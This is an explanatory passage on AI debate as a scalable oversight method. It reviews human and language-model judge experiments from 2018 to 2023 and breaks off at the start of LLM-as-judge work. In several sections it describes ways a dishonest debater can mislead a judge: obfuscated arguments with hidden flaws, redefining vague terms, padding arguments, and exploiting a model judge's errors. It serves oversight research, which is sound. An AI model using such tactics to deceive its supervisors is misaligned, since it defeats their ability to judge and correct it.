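# Language-model judges and human judges in AI debate experiments

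## Debate between AI systems and the job of the judge

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may know little about the subject, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), with a human judge in mind. Since 2023 many researchers have used a language model as the judge, and it remains unsettled how far their results apply to human judges.

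### Why supervision gets harder

Developers steer language models largely with human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those scores, and the original model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people can't, RLHF rewards answers for sounding true.

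Irving and colleagues arranged tasks by how much a person can do without help. A person can perform some tasks herself, so she can show the machine how. She can't perform others but can recognise when they are done correctly. For example, she can see that a robot landed a backflip without knowing how to steer it through one. With a third kind of task, she can't tell whether even a finished answer is right, because it is too complicated to follow or its flaw is too subtle.

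*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives several ordinary reasons why people may be unable to judge an answer reliably. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law. Designing the best transit system for a city takes more computation than a person can do. People also have biases, and a system that learns from their approval can learn to give answers that appeal to those biases without intending to deceive, since it may have no standard of truth other than what people approve.

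Scalable oversight methods aim to let a weaker supervisor give accurate feedback to a stronger AI system. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a good deal that is outdated or debunked. The challenge is for a group of people with no medical training to get only sound advice from the model, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. Debate is one proposed way to do this.

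### One debate from question to verdict

The 2018 version of the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each of them towards whatever wins.

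After training, the developer can stop at step 2 and use the answer, because the debate serves to shape the system's answers.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters answer a person who asks where to go on vacation. Alice says "Alaska" and Bob says "Bali". The judge likes warm places and leans towards Bali. Alice then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge leans towards Bali again. If Alice has no reply, she loses and the judge chooses Bali.

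The judge changed her mind twice, each time because of a fact she could easily understand but had not thought of. If she had stopped the debate after the opening answers, when she first felt sure, she would have picked Bali without knowing about the passport. If she had stopped one turn later, she would have picked Alaska. She never saw a full comparison of the two places, because the debate followed a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments. She can infer something about the rest of the tree from that line only if Alice is good at the game, because a strong Alice would have used a better objection if she had one. With weak debaters the inference fails, since the winning objection may never come up. Alaska also loses in the 2019 article, which follows another line, where Alice's side complains that Bali is too hot and ends up defending Alaska's pleasant summers until Bob's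 side points out that it is January.

A mathematical example in the 2018 paper shows how little the judge may need to know. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000. The correct answer is 168, but Alice claims 170. She must also say how many are below 500. If she correctly says 95, her total implies 75 in the upper half, where there are actually 73. Bob says the upper half is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one number is left, after about ten halvings. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. The judge can therefore catch Alice's error with simple arithmetic and one primality test, without counting the primes.

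Irving and colleagues generalised this with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replaced the human judge with a procedure H that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time and returns true or false. If H must answer a question q alone, it can handle only easy problems. If a system supplies an answer x and H only checks it, H can handle harder problems, because there only has to be some x for which H(q, x) is true. With an opponent, x must hold up against every reply y, which is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each extra turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the condition. If the number of turns grows polynomially with the size of the question, best play by both sides settles every problem in the class PSPACE, which includes finding the perfect move in a turn-limited game of Go. They described these results only as analogies, and the PSPACE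 result assumes that the judge never errs on the last step.

Real debates depend on the central claim of *AI safety via debate* (2018), that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater with a false answer can expect its opponent to expose it, so honesty is the better strategy. Otherwise, training produces systems that are good at winning with false answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether people could still judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception, which the complexity argument doesn't answer.

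The judge also needs something she can check. Two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge will never see the coin. Passports and prime numbers give her a fact to check, but many questions end in a judgement instead. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that methods of this kind assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each small piece of a question. On research questions, experts may keep disagreeing about the pieces, such as how much weight an experiment deserves.

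### Scoring the judge

To find out whether a debate helped the judge, an experimenter needs questions whose answers she knows and the judge doesn't. Bowman and colleagues described the full design, known as sandwiching, in which non-experts use a model and experts check the outcome at the end. Most debate studies use a simpler design that pairs each question's agreed right answer with one wrong answer. They report judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right, which would average 50% if the judge guessed.

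An accuracy figure for debate is hard to interpret without a comparison. In direct answering, the judge sees the question and both options and answers alone. If the debaters have a text that the judge may not read, researchers can also test a judge who has the full text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, called these the "naive" and "expert" judges. Their accuracies serve as a floor and a rough ceiling for debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked the same judge for a prior belief before the debate, instead of running direct answering separately, so they could see which way the judge moved.

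Consultancy is the other standard comparison. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues devised it for their 2023 study. They had the consultant defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, without telling the judge which. Here is how that affects four imaginary judges over 100 questions.

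| How the judge behaves | Correct when the consultant is right (50 questions) | Correct when the consultant is wrong (50 questions) | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always believes the consultant | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Never believes the consultant | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Believes 45 of the 50 right cases and 30 of the 50 wrong ones | 45 | 20 | 65% |

In this set-up, the advice is right half the time, so a judge who accepts right advice at rate a and wrong advice at rate b has an accuracy of ½ + ½(a − b). The judge therefore can't become more accurate by being more trusting or more suspicious in general, only by getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

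The judge who always believes the speaker cannot do so in a debate, because the two debaters contradict each other. Accuracy is now the share of questions on which the debater with the right answer wins, and it must exceed 65% to improve on the fourth judge's score in consultancy. If the same judge knows 40 of 100 answers on her own and guesses the other 60, getting half of them right, she scores 70%. A debate score of 68% would then beat consultancy but be worse than her score without help. If she scored 90% with the full text, a debate score of 80% would close half the gap between answering alone and reading the text.

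Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a single unreliable expert advises a person who can't verify what it says. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, conceded that this even split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, objected that a consultant is artificially bad at the job when it must defend an answer it would never have given.

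The alternative is open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. This is closer to daily use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. But accuracy can be misleading in this setup. If the consultant is right on 85 questions out of 100, a judge who always believes it scores 85% while approving all 15 errors. In training, those approvals would reward wrong answers. How often the judge accepts right answers and how often she rejects wrong ones are therefore more useful measures than average accuracy. Of all these comparisons, the one with direct answering, where the judge answers alone, seems the hardest to dispute, since a supervision method should at least do better than an unaided supervisor.

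### Two ways to make a judge weaker

No one yet has the superhuman debaters that the proposal is about, so experimenters create a gap between debaters and judge by other means.

In debates with information asymmetry, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. The judge may be as capable as the debaters and could easily answer the question after reading the whole text. Studies of this type typically use long fictional stories, so that the judge can't know the answer beforehand. The debaters can quote passages, and software checks these against the original, so the judge can trust that the quotes are accurate.

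The other gap is in capability. The judge and debaters have the same information, but the debaters are better at making sense of it. A patient looking at her own X-ray while two radiologists disagree about it is in a similar position. She can already see the same image they can, so showing it to her again won't help.

The manager needs someone to find the right clip, while the patient needs someone to explain a shadow on the film in steps that she can check, which may not be possible. Elasky and colleagues drew roughly this distinction between retrieving evidence and verifying an answer. Kenton and colleagues wrote that a hidden text limits how much of debate's predicted advantage an experiment can show, because superhuman systems will probably surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well as in access to documents. Hidden texts are still relevant because some future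 questions will concern material that no supervisor has time to read. Irving and colleagues planned for this by letting debaters reveal small pieces of a large input.

A capability gap is harder to build and measure than an information gap. Carro and colleagues chose debaters that rank above the judges on general benchmarks, recruited people without expertise in the topics, and acknowledged that the measure is imperfect. Withholding a text from the judge is much simpler, which may be why some researchers use it to create both kinds of gap. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, the researchers "engineer the capability gap using information asymmetry".

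### Help for a weaker judge and help for people

Experimenters often treat it as the same question whether debate helps a weaker judge and whether it helps people. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), for example, describes the judge as "the human or weak model providing feedback". The complexity argument for debate encourages this, since its judge is any procedure with limited computing time.

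Judges can be weak in different ways. A small language model may have learned from much the same data as the debater it judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of the variant of RLHF in which a model supplies the feedback, warns that its judge and the system being supervised had similar architectures and training data, and that the gap between people and superhuman AI might lead to different failures. Human judges bring beliefs they are reluctant to give up. A debater could in principle learn to exploit either weakness, and an argument that misleads one judge may not persuade the other.

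Evidence about weaker models as judges is useful to a developer who plans to have one model supervise another. Elasky and colleagues had this use in mind, and they were more concerned with getting better reward labels than with helping a human reader. A problem arises when the model judge stands in for people, as it did for Kenton and colleagues. They listed as a key uncertainty whether people could follow and accurately judge a superhuman system's arguments. Doubt about people as judges led debate's proponents to call for social scientists in 2019.

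In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues suggested saving human time by training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it decide most debates. They also proposed testing the model by showing it and a person the same debate and checking whether they agree. That test isn't possible in a study that uses only model judges.

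## Human judges and the call for social scientists, 2018–2022

The first debate experiment, in Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, had a machine as its judge. The experiment was a game using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image that was hidden from the judge, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a single non-black pixel until the judge had seen four or six. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could pick pixels that pointed to the wrong digit. The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Language models became common as judges only from 2023.

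The debaters were search programs. Before each move, a program played out 10,000 possible continuations and scored them by the judge's response. The table shows how often the correct digit won.

| How the judge gets its pixels | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| From debaters, when the liar may change its digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| From debaters, when the liar must stick to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

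Irving and colleagues report in their abstract that debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Part of that gain comes from an easier task, because the judge chooses among ten digits on its own but between only two in the last row of the table. They also helped the liar by playing each image against all nine wrong digits and counting a loss if any of the nine succeeded. The middle row is the closer comparison because the judge still chooses among ten digits, and the liar wins whenever the judge names any wrong one. In that row, debate added 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

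Most successful lies were claims that the image showed an 8 or a 9. For example, a liar could pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected that their rules caused this, because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest debater could not point to the gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game. Two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog and argue in words about which it is, and they may draw rectangles on it. The judge sees the words and rectangles but not the photo, and each debater may reveal only one pixel. For example, Alice might say that a small rectangle covers the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about one pixel, and Alice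 reveals it. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left a formal test for later.

### Why people had to be studied

In February 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell, also at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the method depended on facts about people that machine-learning researchers weren't equipped to find out.

Irving and Askell argued that because debaters learn whatever wins the judge's vote, debate is useful only if the arguments that best convince a person also lead to the truth. They hypothesized that optimal play "results in true, useful answers to questions."

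They thought the hypothesis could hold because a person can follow an argument that she couldn't have come up with, and can check whether it contradicts itself and whether it fits the facts she can look up. Debate can reduce or amplify a judge's bias, depending on how she responds when it comes up. If she gives it up when someone points it out, a debater can win by pointing it out, and her verdicts end up less biased than she is. If she prefers to hear it confirmed, the debater who confirms it wins, and training makes both debaters better at confirming it.

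Irving and Askell therefore suggested, tentatively, that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with judges below it. The 2018 paper hinted at the same idea, since its complexity argument implies that a good enough judge is limited only by the debaters. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and gave two ways it could be wrong. The zone between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. They didn't know whether people are above or below the threshold. If the idea is right, a good result with one kind of judge can't be assumed to hold for another, even with the same questions and debaters.

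AI systems couldn't yet debate in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI debaters while other people judged. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human–computer interaction research, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, except that here everyone would know the debaters were people. An experiment with three people needs no machine learning, so a social scientist could run it. From 2023 on, many experimenters instead replaced the human judge with a language model.

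Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to answer seven questions:

1. **How skilled are people as judges by default?** An untrained person picked at random might fall for convincing fallacies, and the debaters would then learn to use them.
2. **Can we distinguish good judges from bad judges?** Researchers could compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of experts. Ideally the filter would work even when nobody knows the right answer.
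3. **Does judging ability carry over between domains?** If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust judges on new questions raised by very capable AI systems.
4. **Can we train people to be better judges?** The candidates included practice, peer review, tournaments, debiasing exercises and argument mapping, in which a person draws out the structure of an argument.
5. **What questions are people better at answering?** People may reason better about "3 out of 10 patients" than about a probability of 30%, for instance.
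6. **Can restrictions on debate make it easier to judge?** Calm, factual statements might be easier to judge than emotional ones, or it might be the other way round.
7. **How can people work together to judge better?** They could take a majority vote, talk the answer through or review each other's verdicts.

Majority voting among independent judges improves accuracy when each judge is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is right less than half the time. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict 64.8% of the time by voting. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers their accuracy to 35.2%.

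Several of the questions came from the 2018 paper, in which Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They listed possible remedies, such as voting, training and better instructions, and cited psychologists who had partly predicted people's belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. The 2019 article added the example of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Short training there also helped forecasters in general. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

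### What a good experiment would need

Irving and Askell also listed the requirements for a good test. The experimenter must know the right answer, while the judge must find the wrong one plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and a full proof must be too long to fit into the debate, or else the honest side can write it out. The judge needs some facts to check. The debaters must also not reveal that they are lying through tone of voice or hesitation, since an AI system might have no such tells. Some of these requirements conflict. For example, experts who know enough to debate a realistic question may have no practice in lying about it.

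"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" puts the most emphasis on the skill of the debaters. The experiment has to test whether honesty is the winning strategy, and debaters picked at random can't show that, because with practice they might learn to lie successfully. A reluctant or clumsy human liar would make debate look better than it is. The cat-and-dog game had this weakness, because a judge could give both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details of the photo as possible, and a human liar would struggle to invent them that fast.

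Irving and Askell had tried a few debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson who judged it live picked the liar, because he had misunderstood the question. He hardly spoke during the debate, so the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In another, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Each debater could truthfully quote one sentence from Wikipedia and could lie about everything else. Everyone who judged this debate, including several people who only read the transcript, correctly identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell presented it as an illustration, not as data, but their experience suggests the outcome may depend on whether the judge can ask questions.

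### Sentences that convince a model and a person

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) optimized evidence to convince a model and then showed it to people, an early test of whether success with a model judge carries over to human judges.

The experiments used RACE and DREAM, two sets of multiple-choice reading tests written for Chinese students of English. For each answer option, right or wrong, a program called an evidence agent picked the sentence from the passage that would make the judge most likely to choose that option. The judges included BERT, an early language model, and much simpler programs that counted matching words. The agents could only copy sentences, so they could mislead by choosing selectively but couldn't make anything up.

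Perez and colleagues used two main types of agent. A search agent tried every sentence on the judge and kept the one that worked best. A learned agent was a second model that predicted how the judge would react, without trying the sentences on it. The researchers then gave crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the question, the options and one chosen sentence in place of the passage. They used 100 questions from each test and collected five human answers for every option and agent. The table shows the results for RACE, which has four options per question, as how often people picked the option that the sentence was meant to support.

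| Sentence shown | When that option was right | When that option was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| Chosen by a search agent using BERT | 68.4% | 28.4% |
| Chosen by the best learned agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |

The best agent persuaded people about as well as a human helper did. It was more persuasive for right answers, which is encouraging for debate, but people already favored those answers. Without a sentence to read, they picked the right option 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The agent's sentence added about 22 points for a right answer and 15 for a wrong one. The 15-point increase nearly doubled the rate at which people accepted wrong answers.

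The search agent used BERT directly and found the evidence that BERT judged strongest, but people found the learned agent's sentences more convincing. Perez and colleagues suggested that direct search sometimes finds an odd sentence that sways the model for no reason a person would accept, and that a learned agent is less likely to choose such sentences because it is less able to predict them. If so, the harder an agent optimizes against one model, the less of its success may carry over to people. On DREAM, the two types of agent did about equally well, possibly because it had 14 times less training data.

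Perez and colleagues also ran a version closer to a debate, in which one agent per answer option chose a sentence and people saw all the chosen sentences together. With the best agents, people answered 73.2% of RACE questions correctly after seeing about 3 sentences, compared with 82.3% when they read the whole passage of about 18. On DREAM the figures were 83.8% and 93.0%.

These are the best results out of eight agents. A simple program that ignored the answer options and picked the sentences most similar to the question raised people's accuracy to 69.7% on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM. Several agents did worse, so most of the gain came from giving readers a few relevant sentences, and little came from competition between agents.

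### Human debates at OpenAI

Meanwhile, OpenAI's Reflection-Humans team took up the 2019 plan. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano led the work with Long Ouyang and Irving. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the second half of 2019, when the team looked for procedures that would let a non-expert get correct answers out of experts. Most of their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles with clear answers that surprise most people. One person argued for the right answer, another for a worse one, and a third judged.

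Free-form written debates didn't work very well, even with smart and motivated judges. When a question became awkward, the dishonest debater could call it ambiguous and steer the judge's attention elsewhere. He could also use a vague term and decide what it meant after seeing his opponent's reply. In response, the team asked judges to decide which answer was better, because whether an answer was "true" often depended on definitions, and let debaters cross-examine each other about what a statement meant. These experiments addressed the sixth question on the 2019 list, about making debates easier to judge.

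They then met a difficulty that rules of this kind didn't remove, which Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing a fatal error that is very hard to find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show where the argument fails.

In the 2018 prime-counting example, Bob caught Alice because he could always tell which half of her count was false, so he could lead the judge down to one number. But suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is flawed, and Bob can't find it. If he must pick a step to challenge, he has about a 1 in 100 chance of picking the flawed one. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound step and Alice looks honest. The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because an honest debater sometimes needs one, and a dishonest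 opponent could then cast doubt on it in the same way.

A better judge alone would not fix this, because even one who checks each step perfectly sees only the step that the debaters bring to her. The 2018 complexity argument avoided the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know where the error is. Barnes and Christiano had no solution. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since supported theoretical work on the problem, and some researchers believe a newer protocol may avoid it, as long as small changes in the probabilities behind an argument don't change its conclusion much.

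Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters, including paid contractors. Michael and colleagues later described these as small-scale experiments on tricky questions, meant to find the limits of optimal debate. The experiments are good evidence that certain lies can win, but they weren't designed to measure how often judges are right, and they show very little about how often an ordinary judge would believe those lies.

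### Two studies in which arguments didn't help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, April 2022) was the first of these studies to measure how opposing arguments affect a large group of human judges. It used stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, from a reading test called QuALITY. The researchers paired each right answer with a wrong one that earlier readers had either chosen in a hurry or named as the best decoy after reading the whole story. Fourteen professional writers read the stories, then argued for one of the two answers in at most 500 characters and attached one to three quotes from the story. For each judge who accepted their answer, writers earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

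The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story during that time. They rotated through three conditions, in which they saw only the story, the story with quotes for both answers, or the story with the quotes and the arguments. Three workers judged each question.

For about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that hurried readers had often chosen and that people who had read the whole story had named the best decoy. Workers answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes, and 71.7% with the quotes and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions. The quotes helped, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further. Perez and colleagues also found that a few relevant sentences can help readers a lot.

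Parrish and colleagues thought one reason might be that the two sides never answered each other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022). New writers read the existing arguments and wrote a counter-argument to each. One question was about what an alien ship in a story mainly cared about. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. One writer countered the wrong answer by pointing out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. On the other side, a writer called the argument for the right answer deceptive because it left out that the ship's masters had set up the ship as a trap for the passengers.

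This time they chose the judges with much more care. They took 144 applications, hired 32 people and kept the 16 who did best in a trial round. Each judge had five minutes per judgment and could look at the story. The judge answered once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could also abstain. In one version of the task, the pay made it worth answering when the judge was at least 60% sure, and in the other at least 75% sure. These are the second answers, in percent:

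| What the judge saw | Pay favours answering from | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotes | 60% sure | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 60% sure | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Story and quotes | 75% sure | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 75% sure | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Judges with arguments were right slightly less often in both versions. None of the differences due to arguments was statistically significant, and with only 16 judges the study could have missed a small effect. Under the looser pay rule, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. Parrish and colleagues suggested that arguments might do some harm when the stakes are low and have no effect when they are higher.

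Weak writing probably doesn't explain the result. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and every type averaged more than 7 out of 10. Counter-arguments for right answers averaged highest, at 7.9, and those for wrong answers averaged 7.1. Most counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

The design of the test is a better explanation. These judges could open the story and had the key quotes in front of them, so they knew almost as much as the debaters and had little to learn from the arguments. Irving and Askell had warned that debate is only interesting when the debaters know more than the judge. The judges also couldn't ask questions, and asking questions had mattered in the computer-science debates. The debates had only two turns, which is few given how often the judge in the vacation example changed her mind.

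Some questions were also hard to debate because both answers could be defended. The honest writer could point to a fact in the story when one option was plainly false, but on questions about something like the story's mood, the raters felt that one answer was only better than the other.

Michael and colleagues later drew similar conclusions about the design when their own debates on the same kind of question went better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that they attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who couldn't read the story at all, and judges who could question the debaters. Parrish and colleagues wrote in April that their study was not strong evidence against debate in general, and acknowledged in October that debate might still help with highly technical tasks.

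### Human judges at the end of 2022

The 2022 studies also contain some evidence on the 2019 questions, including whether some people are better judges than others. In the one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues found that workers who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43. That held even when one of the conditions had no arguments, so it may only mean that some people search a story faster. Practice raised accuracy by about four points over a worker's tasks. The gain was similar with and without arguments, so it too probably reflects familiarity with the task more than better judgment of arguments.

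Workers favored longer arguments, which was the clearest sign of a bias that a debater could exploit. For every ten extra words in an argument, they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and each extra quote added 4.2 points. Yet arguments for right answers were no longer on average than those for wrong ones. A debater trained to persuade these workers would presumably learn to write up to the 500-character limit and attach every quote it was allowed, amplifying the workers' bias as Irving and Askell feared.

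Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading. Neither group was clearly more accurate. A supervisor who stops reading the arguments because half of them are meant to mislead her cannot benefit from the debate, however good the honest side is.

None of these experimenters tested whether judges do better in groups, or whether people who judge well on stories also judge well on physics. They also never had people judge a debate that AI systems had written in their own words. The agents of Perez and colleagues could only copy sentences, and the debaters in the other experiments with human judges were people.

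## Language models become debaters and then judges, 2023

By 2023 language models could write arguments in their own words. Michael and colleagues at New York University had people judge debates between copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and compared them with debates between people. Around the same time, a researcher at Anthropic used language models as both debaters and judges. Researchers have since used far stronger models, and from 2024 they showed the same debates to human and model judges, so the 2023 accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest.

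### People and GPT-4 as debaters

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Parrish and colleagues had used. They kept only questions that most hurried readers had answered wrongly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Nineteen people, including twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team, served as debaters and judges.

The judge began by estimating how likely each answer was to be correct. In 91% of debates she was nearly undecided, putting both answers between 45% and 55%. Each debater could then write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. After each round the judge could ask questions and update her probabilities, and then either stop or accept a small penalty to continue.

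The judge's final score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability she gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. Saying 50% and stopping at once scores −1. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Ignoring the penalty for continuing, a judge who is right 80% of the time averages about −0.72 if she always reports 80% confidence and about −1.34 if she always reports 99%.

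The table shows the results for all 413 sessions. People judged every one of them.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotes per round (characters, limit 500) | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

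With human debaters, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Some questions had doubtful answer keys, so Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. Accuracy also varied a lot between judges, though some of that spread is luck because each judged so few debates. The best two got all 36 of their human debates right, and the top half were right at least 90% of the time.

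The judges' scores are less encouraging. Only human debates averaged better than −1, the score a judge could get by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start. In the other settings, judges were right at least 74% of the time, but extra rounds and confident mistakes lowered their scores enough to cancel out the benefit. Judges in every setting were overconfident when they said they were more than 90% sure. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

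Judges did no better with GPT-4 debates than with GPT-4 consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, judges picked the right one 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges picked the right one only 60% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggested that a judge can identify a dishonest consultant by catching one clumsy lie, but may still doubt an honest consultant after catching none.

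GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for responsiveness to its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people.

Michael and colleagues saw a trend in accuracy as they went from GPT-4 to more skilled human debaters: it rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If that trend continues, debate will become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing, and relying on a single adviser will become more dangerous. But the trend is based on only two figures for each method, and neither GPT-4 figure differed significantly from the human ones. GPT-4's developers had also trained it to be helpful and honest, so its clumsy lies may be a result of that training and a poor guide to what a system trained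 to win would do.

The researchers also examined the sessions that judges got wrong, about 25 in each of the two human settings. A session could have more than one error. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked or misused evidence in the story. In 38% of the failed debates, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in a third, the judge stopped after a single round or as soon as she changed her mind. Requiring one more round would prevent some of these mistakes.

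The comparison has some weaknesses. Human debates started in February 2023, but the team added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and the mix of participants changed over those months. Judges also had no prior opinions about the stories. Michael and colleagues pointed out that the results are therefore weak evidence about questions on which people hold strong views, which were one of the main worries in 2019.

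### A judge trained on human verdicts

Michael and colleagues took almost a year to get from their first pilots to final results. Each person could judge only one question per story, because the first debate would reveal parts of the plot. Training debaters by reinforcement learning takes far more verdicts than a team can collect this way.

They therefore proposed using a model as the judge in the next stage. Skilled human judges would first decide debates on many subjects, and the researchers would train a model on those decisions, the correct answers, or both. The debaters would then practise against each other with the model as judge. People would keep judging new debates to check the model as the debaters improved, since the debaters might otherwise learn to exploit the model's errors.

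Michael and colleagues also pointed out that a language-model judge, unlike a human one, has probably read the QuALITY stories in training, because they are in the public domain. If the judge already knows the answer, its verdict doesn't depend on the arguments, and the debaters learn nothing from it.

In this plan, trust still came from human judgment. Bowman, who worked on both the New York and the Anthropic projects, described the shared agenda in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, as "human-moderated AI-AI debate". He wanted people to understand for themselves why an answer was correct. But two lines of research were making it seem reasonable to run the experiments without people, at least for a while.

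### Language models as graders

Chatbot developers had the same problem. Open-ended questions have no answer key, and asking people which of two answers they prefer is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a "surrogate for humans" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

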